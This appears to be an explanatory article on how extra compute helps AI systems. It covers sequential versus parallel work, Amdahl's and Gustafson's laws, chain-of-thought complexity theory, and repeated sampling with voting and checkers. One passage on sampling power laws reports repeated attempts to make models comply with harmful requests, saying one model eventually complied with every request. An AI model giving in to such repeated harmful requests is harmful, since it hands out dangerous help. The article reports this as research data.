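# How additional compute can accelerate sequential reasoning, parallel search and test-time work in AI systems

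## Sequential steps, parallel attempts and what speed means

In artificial intelligence, "compute" means both the arithmetic operations a system performs and the hardware that performs them. During training, which takes weeks or months, a model uses compute to learn patterns from a very large body of data. The trained model then uses more compute for every question or task it is given, which researchers call test-time compute. For most of the past decade, AI systems improved mainly because developers put more compute into training. More recently, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing part of the gains has come from refinements after the main training run and from extra compute at the time of use.

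A system with more compute can take each step of its reasoning faster, take more steps, make more attempts at once, or simulate more outcomes before it acts. A person can think for longer or ask colleagues for help, but nobody can add hardware to a brain. Some writers conclude that digital minds (minds that run on computers) would have a lasting advantage over biological ones. How much the extra hardware helps depends on how much of the work must be done in order, and on what "faster" means.

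### How a language model spends compute on a riddle

Bengio and colleagues use a riddle to illustrate how a language model produces text. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. The model processes the riddle as a few dozen tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It converts the tokens into numbers and runs these through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using weights fixed during training. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it normally produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the reply is complete.

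Many of the multiplications within a forward pass do not need each other's results, so the hardware can do them at the same time. This is parallel work. The passes themselves must run one after another, because the tenth token of the reply, for example, depends on the ninth. Operations that each need the result of the one before are called sequential steps (many authors write "serial").

The riddle comes with two replies, both adapted from real AI responses. One begins with the answer "sugar cube" and then explains why a white object might count as dark. The other goes through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then settles on a coffee bean, which is correct. Text that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. In the sugar-cube reply, the explanation comes after the answer and can no longer change it. In the coffee-bean reply, about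 two hundred words precede the answer, so the model ran at least that many forward passes before answering, and each could use the text that earlier passes had produced. One riddle illustrates the difference but doesn't prove that longer reasoning helps in general, and Bengio and colleagues also note that chains of thought can be repetitive or irrelevant.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from the start of a piece of work to its end. If a machine needs one second to write its whole reply to the riddle, the latency is one second. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, across all users and tasks. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper on answering many questions about one shared text, computes throughput as the number of queries divided by the time the whole batch takes.

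A company that owns a thousand such machines can answer a thousand riddles a second, which is a thousand times the throughput of one machine, but a person waiting for one answer still waits one second. The other 999 machines cannot take over some of the forward passes, because each pass needs the token from the pass before. To shorten the wait, the company needs hardware that completes each pass sooner or a model that reaches the answer in fewer passes. A speed in tokens per second is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts the tokens of one reply or of all the replies the hardware is generating at once.

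### Four uses of extra compute, three results

Faster steps are the simplest use. The model writes the same two hundred words about pencils and coffee beans, and they arrive sooner.

More steps make the chain of thought longer, so the reply arrives later unless the steps also become faster. The hope is that the reply will be correct more often.

To make more attempts at once, the company would set all its machines to work on the same riddle. Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so some machines may write "coffee bean" and others "sugar cube". Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate answer is correct. To give the user a correct answer, the system must also pick a correct candidate. This step, called selection, can use a majority vote, a test, a proof checker, or a second model that judges the candidates.

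A system can also spend compute simulating the outcomes of possible actions. A chess program plays out possible continuations before it moves, and a robot can simulate a planned movement before making it. Simulation usually combines sequential and parallel work, because each simulated line is a sequence of steps and separate lines can run at the same time.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "test-time scaling" to mean performance gains from additional compute during use, typically without lasting changes to the model. Its headings for these methods include longer reasoning, repeated sampling, consensus among samples, and search. Faster steps have no separate heading, which makes sense because running the same steps on a faster chip does not change the answer.

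Additional compute can produce the same work sooner, more work in the same time, or a better answer. The four uses of compute do not correspond one-to-one with these results. Faster steps deliver the same answer sooner, but a user willing to wait as long as before can spend the saved time on a longer chain of thought, which may give a better answer. A thousand machines can do more work in the same time by answering a thousand different problems, or they can make a thousand attempts at one problem, which may improve the answer. Evidence for one result therefore does not carry over to another. For example, if a system solves more problems when it has a thousand attempts at each, that does not show how soon it solves any of them.

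### Total work and critical path

Extra machines can finish a task sooner if parts of it can run at the same time. Computer scientists describe this with two quantities. The total work is the number of operations in the task, or the time a single processor would need to do them all. The critical path (also called "span" or "depth") is the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before. The task cannot finish in less time than its critical path takes, however many processors are used.

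*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain the difference between parallel and sequential work. A solver can fill many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle requires a long chain of deductions because each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles and one hard puzzle may require the same total work, but adding processors speeds up only the stack.

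The largest speed-up that any number of processors can achieve is the total work divided by the length of the critical path. Princeton University's course notes *parallel schedules* give the two extremes. If the work and the critical path are equal, the ratio is 1 and nothing can run in parallel. If the work is N operations and the critical path is a single operation, up to N processors can be useful.

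*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives timings for a working system. AgentR calls a language model once to interpret a user's request, again to write search queries, and then once per research paper to score it. The first two calls take about 28 seconds together, and each scoring call takes about 25.4 seconds. Up to five scoring calls can run at once. For a single paper, the estimated total is 53.3 seconds with or without parallel workers. For five papers, it is 154.8 seconds in sequence and 53.3 seconds in parallel, which is 2.9 times as fast. A sixth worker would not make the five-paper case faster, because the critical path (interpret, search, score one paper) already takes the full 53.3 seconds.

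These estimates are probably optimistic. They leave out queueing and rate limits, and they use average call times, although a parallel batch ends only when its slowest call ends. One scoring call in twenty took longer than about 49 seconds.

### Amdahl's law

The same reasoning leads to a formula. Take a task that needs one unit of time, and let f be the share of that time which can be sped up, by a factor of n. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while the share f now takes f/n. The new duration is (1 − f) + f/n, and the speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

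speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes ten hours on one processor, and nine of those hours can be divided among processors, so f is 0.9. With n = 10, the nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, the job takes 1 hour 54 minutes, and the speed-up is 5.3. With n = 1,000, the nine hours shrink to about half a minute and the speed-up is 9.9, which is less than double the speed-up with a hundredth as many processors. As n grows without limit, f/n goes to zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), here 10, because the one sequential hour remains.

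This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, although his original paper has no equations. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against colleagues who expected the next great advances to come from connecting many computers. In the programs he had data on, about 40% of executed instructions managed data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought special-purpose machines might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its original size. He therefore put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. The formula gives roughly those speedups for sequential shares of 20% and a little under 15%, respectively. He concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

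The derivation does not require the speed-up to come from more processors. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a general version in which the total speed-up is 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is a part's share of the original time and each s is the factor by which that part gets faster. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and tests software by itself) might spend 60% of its time generating tokens, 30% running tests and 10% waiting for a person's approval. A chip that generates tokens ten times faster would make the whole task only 2.2 times faster, and an infinitely fast chip would make it 2.5 times faster. If the tests also ran three times faster, the task would be 3.8 times faster with the tenfold chip.

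The formula also assumes that dividing the work adds no overhead, which is rarely true. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared the law with the completion times of teams of one to five AI agents on sets of twenty programming subtasks. Larger teams gave the greatest speed-up when most subtasks were independent and almost none when most formed a chain, as the law predicts. But even on the most parallel tasks, the teams' overall speed-up was lower than the law's prediction, though the shortfall was not significant for one of the three models tested. Amdahl's law therefore gives an upper limit on speed-up but is a poor forecast of what a particular team will achieve.

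### Gustafson's reply

Two decades after Amdahl's paper, John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 for three applications with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for those shares.

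His explanation was that people do not buy a thousand processors to run yesterday's problem. They refine the grid or simulate more time steps until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while loading the program and similar sequential parts stay roughly the same size. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would need for the enlarged problem. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, and N the number of processors, the answer is

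scaled speed-up = N + (1 − N) × s′

For N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.8% this comes to 1,016. The single-processor run in the comparison is hypothetical, as Gustafson labels it in his diagram, so the result measures how much more work the machine does in a given time. It does not mean that the original problem finished a thousand times sooner.

The two formulas are consistent. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) rewrites Gustafson's formula in the form of Amdahl's, with a parallel share that rises with the number of processors. In the example just given, the sequential work that takes 0.8% of the parallel run would take less than 0.001% of the longer single-processor run. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,016.

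AgentR's timings illustrate both Amdahl's law and Gustafson's. With five papers, scoring takes 127 of about 155 seconds, so 82% of the work can run in parallel, and five workers give a speed-up of 2.9. If the user had a hundred papers and the system had a hundred workers (the real one stops at five), scoring would make up 98.9% of the work. One worker would need almost 43 minutes and a hundred would need 53 seconds, a speed-up of 48, which matches Amdahl's formula. Gustafson's point holds too, because the larger job makes good use of the larger machine. Extra workers don't help a user with a single paper, who waits 53 seconds in every case.

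The reply helps only if there is more work of the same kind worth doing. There are always more papers to score, but someone who needs one particular hard Sudoku solved gains nothing from solving a thousand others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to people who work with AI agents. Its model treats the agents as processors and the part of a task that is new enough to require human thought as the sequential share. If that part is a tenth of the task, no number of agents can finish the task more than ten times faster, though the same person could use them to get through more routine problems in a day. The paper's simulations show what follows from these assumptions but, as it acknowledges, do not prove the model.

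## Theory: why some reasoning must be done step by step

Amdahl's law applies to a task whose sequential share is already known. It is harder to tell whether any of a task has to be sequential, because a slow step-by-step procedure may have a fast parallel replacement. One person adding a thousand numbers with a running total needs 999 additions in a row. Five hundred people could each add two of the numbers, 250 of them could add those results in pairs, and so on, until the sum was ready after ten rounds. Complexity theorists, the computer scientists who study how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, try to determine which problems allow such a replacement.

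### Circuits, width and depth

Theorists often describe parallel computation with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes bits (zeros and ones) as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which corresponds to the critical path. The width is the number of gates side by side, which corresponds to the number of processors.

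A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity classes describe how these circuits grow with n. TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with constant depth and polynomial width, meaning that the depth stays within a fixed limit for all n and the width grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The larger class TC also lets the depth grow, but no faster than a fixed power of log n. P is the class of problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in polynomial time.

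TC0 lies inside TC, and TC lies inside P, because a sequential computer can evaluate the gates one at a time. Most researchers believe each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it. The P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems in P but outside TC. A problem in P is P-complete if a computer with very little working memory can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for all of P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find a circuit's output bit given a description of the circuit and its input bits.

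### Rule 110 by hand

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the automaton called Rule 110, a cell's next value depends on the cell itself and its two neighbours. The cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except that it becomes 0 if all three cells are 1. With eight cells, zeros beyond both edges and a single 1 at the right, the first rows are:

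```
row 0   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1   0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
row 2   0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3   0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4   0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
row 5   0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
row 6   0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
```

Getting from row 0 to row 6 takes 48 cell updates. One worker who updates a cell per second needs 48 seconds. Eight workers can each take a column and finish in 6 seconds. A ninth worker has nothing to do, because nobody can start on row 6 before row 5 exists.

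More hardware can still save some time through lookup tables. A cell's value two rows later depends on five cells, so a table with 32 entries lets the workers skip every other row. But the table grows exponentially with the number of rows jumped. Jumping a thousand rows at once would require a table covering every pattern of 2,001 cells, or about 10^602 entries.

Some automata have a shortcut. If the rule were "copy your left neighbour", you could find row 1,000 by shifting row 0 a thousand places. Rule 110 very probably has no general shortcut. Liu and colleagues explain in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that it can carry out any computation, and that predicting its cells is as hard to parallelise as any problem in P.

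The eight workers were still useful. For a thousand rows of a thousand cells, a thousand processors reduce a million updates to a thousand rounds. If TC is smaller than P, no polynomial number of processors can, in general, reduce those thousand rounds to a few dozen, or to any number that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size.

### One forward pass has a fixed depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token position a weighted sum of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. Constant-depth circuits can do this arithmetic as long as the numbers have limited precision. A model's number of layers is fixed, so a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper, and a single forward pass stays within TC0. According to *On the Expressive Power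 of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought point to this limit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for models that store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after each addition. One forward pass of such a model stays within AC0, which is TC0 without MAJORITY gates. AC0 has been proved to be strictly smaller than TC0.

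Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and asks where each cup ends up. Two consecutive shuffles combine into one, so a team could combine a thousand shuffles in ten rounds, as with the thousand numbers. The cup problem is therefore in TC. Researchers believe it is not in TC0, because the number of rounds grows slowly with n and eventually exceeds any fixed number of layers.

### How written steps add depth

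A chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model, which can read 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, one per layer, because it processes all positions at once. Writing the same number of tokens takes 3,145,728 sequential steps because the model must go through all 96 layers for each token.

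Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power this adds. Their proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine did. When it needs to know what is on a tape at some place, attention looks back for the relevant earlier token. In this way t written tokens can reproduce t steps of the machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps. Together the two imitations give these results:

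| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | only problems that need no more than about log n of memory |
| about n | among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve |
| about n² | among others, whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

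The constructions use an idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and they slightly generalise one of its standard components. The claim that a model cannot solve the problems in the lower rows without written steps also depends on the unproved separations. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps, and they note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

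Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. They showed that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition parallelises well, and a shallow model learned it without a chain of thought. On the other three tasks (combining permutations, repeated squaring and the circuit value problem), models needed only a few layers with a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed without one.

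*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without assuming any unproved separation, that slightly more written steps always let the same kind of idealised transformer solve more problems, provided the budget is at least about n steps. For example, n^1.01 steps can solve problems that n steps cannot. The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result that more time lets a Turing machine solve more problems. Combined with the imitations above, the theorem directly separates only widely spaced budgets, such as t and t⁹. The paper extends this to closely spaced budgets by padding inputs with blank symbols. If two neighbouring budgets were equally powerful, padding would make the next two equal as well, and so on, until the chain linked two budgets far enough apart to contradict the theorem.

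This result concerns the number of steps a transformer writes, which also measures its total work. It leaves open whether a more parallel machine could do the same work in fewer rounds, which still depends on whether TC is smaller than P.

### Dots in place of words

Written tokens give a model more positions to compute at and intermediate results that later passes can use. Researchers can separate these two effects by replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens such as dots. The dots are known in advance, so the model can process all of them in a single pass. They therefore add parallel computation but no dependent steps.

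*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens is still within TC0, but shows that the extra parallel computation can be useful. In its main task, the model receives a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The model can use each filler token to add one pair of strings and look for a third that completes the sum, and it can check the pairs in parallel.

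A four-layer model with 34 million parameters solved the task perfectly with dots. Models without dots had low accuracy on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. But using dots was hard to learn, and the model needed example chains of thought whose steps were independent of each other. It did not learn from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results.

Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens on common benchmarks. More recent models do benefit from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier models perform hidden multi-step reasoning over filler tokens, and that intermediate values can be recovered from their internal states. This is compatible with the theory, because a large model can have enough layers to carry out a few dependent steps. The theory implies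 only that adding filler tokens cannot increase the number of such steps indefinitely.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. They propose four kinds of inherently serial problem, some better supported than others.

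The case that step-by-step simulation is necessary is strongest for cellular automata, because it rests on P-completeness proofs. For many interacting bodies, the argument is that idealised billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting their positions would also have to predict the results of arbitrary computations.

For sequential decisions, Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an artificial game. The player sees a complicated circuit and a simple chain of gates, and must commit to one. The reward depends on how deep into the chosen network the player can find a gate that outputs 1. To choose well, the player must estimate roughly how deep the 1s reach in the complicated circuit, and doing so even to within a constant factor is P-complete. If TC is smaller than P, every parallel strategy therefore does arbitrarily badly in some version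 of the game. The theorem shows that some decision problems are inherently serial, but not that common ones are.

The theoretical support for the claim that reasoning must be done step by step is weakest for mathematical question answering. Liu and colleagues observe that school word problems can be represented as networks of arithmetic operations, much like the circuit value problem. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, and a typical word problem has only a handful of operations.

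Diffusion models look sequential but may not be. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps until an image, a video or text remains, running a network called the backbone at every step. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a backbone in TC0 can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps.

The proof starts from a known bound on how far the model's output distribution is from the correct one:

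error ≤ c × ( (d/T) × (log T)³ + ε × √(log T) )

Here T is the number of steps, d measures the dimension of the set of possible answers, ε is the average error of the trained backbone, and c is a constant. If d does not grow with the size of the problem and ε is small enough, some fixed T brings the error below one half, so the model answers correctly more often than not. Running a constant-depth network a fixed number of times is still a constant-depth computation. A majority vote over several runs, with suitable random numbers built in, then removes the remaining uncertainty. The proof shows that such numbers exist but gives no efficient way to find them.

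Practice seems consistent with the theorem. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a diffusion language model did about equally well with 32 steps and with 1,024. But the theorem does not cover answers whose dimension grows with the problem, which could include long texts. It also does not cover backbones that are poorly trained or trained for a different purpose. Such backbones could in principle carry out any computation over enough steps.

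### When one long chain replaces exponentially many short ones

A user with spare compute can run one long chain of thought, or run many short ones and take a vote among their answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares these options using a puzzle about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The model receives a list of links in random order, a starting point and two possible targets. Exactly one target is connected to the start, and the model must say which. Guessing is right half the time.

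The first theorem compares one long chain with a majority vote over many short ones. A chain whose length is polynomial in the size of the graph can always solve the puzzle by ordinary search, but a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length cannot do noticeably better than guessing on the hardest graphs. The proof treats the short chains and their vote as a single circuit. Each chain is a fixed number of forward passes, so it has constant depth, and the vote adds one MAJORITY gate. The combined circuit is therefore still in TC0, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that graph connectivity is not.

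The exponential gap in the paper's title comes from a simplified model of a chain of thought, which can learn about the graph only by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. For example, a route might have d junctions, each with one path that reaches the next junction in l steps and another that takes 2l. The two paths look the same at the start. The shortest route takes d × l steps, so a chain limited to that many steps must take the shorter path at every junction. The probability of this is at most 1 in 2^d, or about one in a million for 20 junctions.

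The theorem also covers longer chains. If the budget is below 1.5 × d × l by any fixed fraction, a chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as junctions are added, so a vote needs exponentially many chains to compensate. With a budget slightly above 2 × d × l, a single chain almost always succeeds. On these graphs, making a chain a little more than a third longer can therefore replace exponentially many extra attempts.

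Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved real transformers are limited to such local exploration, but their experiments support the idea. They trained four-layer transformers on graphs of this type with added dead ends. On graphs with five stages, models trained on complete search records, including wrong turns, traced a valid route every time. Models trained on direct paths from start to target did so in 11% of cases, and models trained only on shortest paths never did. Sampling more answers from the models with short chains helped only as much as repeated guessing would, even though a checker could recognise any valid route.

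Three open language models with 32 billion parameters each showed the same pattern on smaller graphs. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept the models reasoning by replacing each attempt to stop with the word "wait", cut the chains off at various lengths up to 4,096 tokens, and took votes over up to 64 of them. The models needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many tokens to describe their approach. Voting helped only after that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that once chains are long enough, making more attempts uses compute more efficiently than lengthening the chains further.

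Graph connectivity shows this gap even though it has fast parallel algorithms. In one such algorithm, the first round lists each point's direct neighbours. Each later round adds to a point's list the lists of every point already on it, which doubles the distance covered. After eleven rounds, each list includes everything within 1,024 links. Connectivity is therefore in TC, which makes it a parallel problem by Liu and colleagues' definition.

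The points in this algorithm exchange results after every round, while the short chains share nothing until the vote. A forward pass does let positions exchange information, but only once per layer. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer which repeats its layers about log n times can solve problems in the class TC1, including graph connectivity. *Let Me Think!* therefore shows a limit of independent short attempts by models of fixed depth, and parallel hardware in general can do better.

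### From worst cases to practice

All of these theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and most concern the hardest cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be inherently serial in general even when a parallel method handles most of the cases people meet. Real problems also have a fixed size, so if a question requires fewer sequential steps than the model has layers, the limit on what one forward pass can compute does not matter. The positive results show that some transformer can solve a problem with enough written steps, but not that training will produce that transformer.

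Accepting an approximate answer can also make a sequential problem parallel. A planner that looks only ten moves ahead has a critical path of ten moves, however long the game lasts, and its choices may be good enough. Whether this works depends on the problem. In the circuit game, for example, computing even a rough estimate is P-complete.

For problems beyond P, the main obstacle is usually the total amount of work. Most researchers believe that Sudoku, which Liu and colleagues use to illustrate sequential reasoning, is such a problem when the grid can be any size, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. A solver that runs out of forced deductions has to guess a digit and follow the consequences. Separate machines can follow separate guesses, so extra processors help even though each line of deduction is sequential. But the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the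 number of blanks, so faster steps and more machines are eventually not enough.

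## Theory: what more attempts at once can buy

Many copies of a language model can attempt the same problem separately. How much this helps depends on how likely it is that at least one attempt is right, and on whether the system can identify it.

### Coverage of a single problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

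coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of a success. An even chance takes 69 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 459. For any small p, these numbers are about 0.7/p and 4.6/p, so a problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts.

Running attempts in parallel also shortens the average wait for the first success. Suppose each attempt takes one minute and succeeds with probability p, and a checker recognises a correct answer as soon as it appears. A single machine needs 1/p minutes on average, or 100 minutes for p = 0.01. With k machines, each one-minute round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the average wait is 1/(1 − (1 − p)^k) minutes.

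| Machines | Average wait in minutes | Speed-up | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 105 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 63 | 158 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 100 | 1,000 |

While kp is well below 1, the speed-up is almost k and total compute rises only slightly, because two machines rarely succeed in the same round. At larger k, most of the additional attempts are redundant. The speed-up can never exceed 1/p, because even a successful first attempt takes a full minute, which is the critical path.

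### Attempts that share an error

The formula overstates coverage if the attempts tend to fail together. For example, a system might write one plan and give it to every copy of the model. If the plan is sound, which happens half the time, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Otherwise, the plan contains a mistake that makes every attempt fail. The average success rate is still 1%, but at least one of 69 attempts succeeds only 38% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise this above 50%. A second plan would help more than a thousand further attempts at the first.

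Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that in general, for a given average success rate, correlation between attempts can only lower coverage. They also estimated the correlation in practice, using five separate sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. On a scale where 0 means independent attempts and 1 means that all attempts in a session succeed or fail together, the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. Repeated attempts by one model at one problem therefore behave almost like independent draws. If the model has a systematic misconception about a problem, p for that problem is low or zero.

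### Why averages improve more slowly

Suppose attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p. Each further attempt then multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 1 − p, so this failure rate falls exponentially. If p is 0.5, twenty attempts leave about one chance in a million of failure. The average failure rate over a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) usually falls much more slowly.

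Consider a benchmark whose problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate is again 0.5, but the average failure rate after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After twenty attempts, the model still fails on one problem in 21 (almost 5%). One more attempt halved the failure rate on the single problem, but halving it on this benchmark takes about twice as many total attempts, however many the model has already made. A quantity that shrinks by the same factor each time k doubles follows a power law.

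The difference comes from problems with a very small success rate p. Twenty attempts solve nearly every problem with p above 0.2, so most of the remaining failures are on problems the model almost never solves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls like k^−b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). (They work with the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate once failures are rare.) The evenly spread benchmark has b = 1. With b = 0.3, a larger share of problems has a tiny p, and each halving of the failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts.

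Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against existing records of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. They also used records of repeated attempts to make AI systems comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate fell exponentially on each individual problem or request, while the average failure rates generally followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the budget, so no group of requests had a very small p, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

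This makes it risky to extrapolate a coverage curve. A problem still unsolved after 10,000 attempts may have a p of one in 100,000, or the model may be unable to solve it at all. In the second case, coverage levels off below 100% however many attempts the model makes.

### Voting for an answer

Selection is simplest with a perfect checker. Accuracy then equals coverage, because the system can keep trying until an answer passes. Software that checks formal proofs comes close to a perfect checker, since it accepts only valid proofs. If a checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, the system usually needs only a few more attempts.

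Most questions have no such checker, so a common substitute is to return the most frequent answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over three attempts is right 65% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35% and about 2% of the time. In both cases, coverage rises towards 100% as attempts are added.

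With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a correct answer that appears in only 20% of attempts but wins because the other 80% all give different answers. The correct answer only needs to be the model's most likely one.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a bound on how quickly the vote settles. If there are m possible answers, and the most likely one leads the runner-up by a margin γ in probability, then k votes return the most likely answer with probability of at least

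1 − (m − 1) × e^(−kγ²/2)

For three answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, γ is 0.1, and a thousand votes return the leading answer at least 98.7% of the time. The bound holds whether or not that answer is correct. With more votes, accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. In Bay and Yearick's records of the small Llama model, 88% of the problems had a correct answer among the 256 attempts, but the vote returned it for only 45%.

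It would help to know in advance which problems voting will help with. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models and hard science questions, tested two signals that take little compute: agreement among a few attempts and the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither identified those problems. Using different models as voters may not help much, because they can share errors. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

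### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programmers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A flawed program can pass if the tests miss the flaw. Suppose a model writes a correct program 1% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program but also 2% of the incorrect ones. Among 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct programs and 198 incorrect ones pass. A system that returns the first passing program is therefore right about one time in three. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they do not change this share. In general, if the tests accept a fraction f of incorrect programs, accuracy on the problem cannot exceed

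p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With the same tests, a model that writes correct programs half the time could reach an accuracy of 98%. Repeated attempts can therefore help weaker models most, but those models also depend most on the quality of the checker.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two collections of simple programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs failed the hidden tests. For several models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, one of the stronger models of the time. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o through repeated attempts, however much compute it uses.

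Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They treated compute as free and set the harm from delivering a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one. For the four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, the best limit was five attempts or fewer. The limit is low because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts. A system that is still trying after ten probably faces a hard task, and on hard tasks more of the passing programs are wrong. The best limit was much higher for some models when errors did less harm, and it fell to zero when errors were harmful enough.

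These measurements cover only short programs and tests written by people. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies wherever a checker accepts some wrong answers, but its height varies with the checker, the model and the task.

### How slowly the best of n improves

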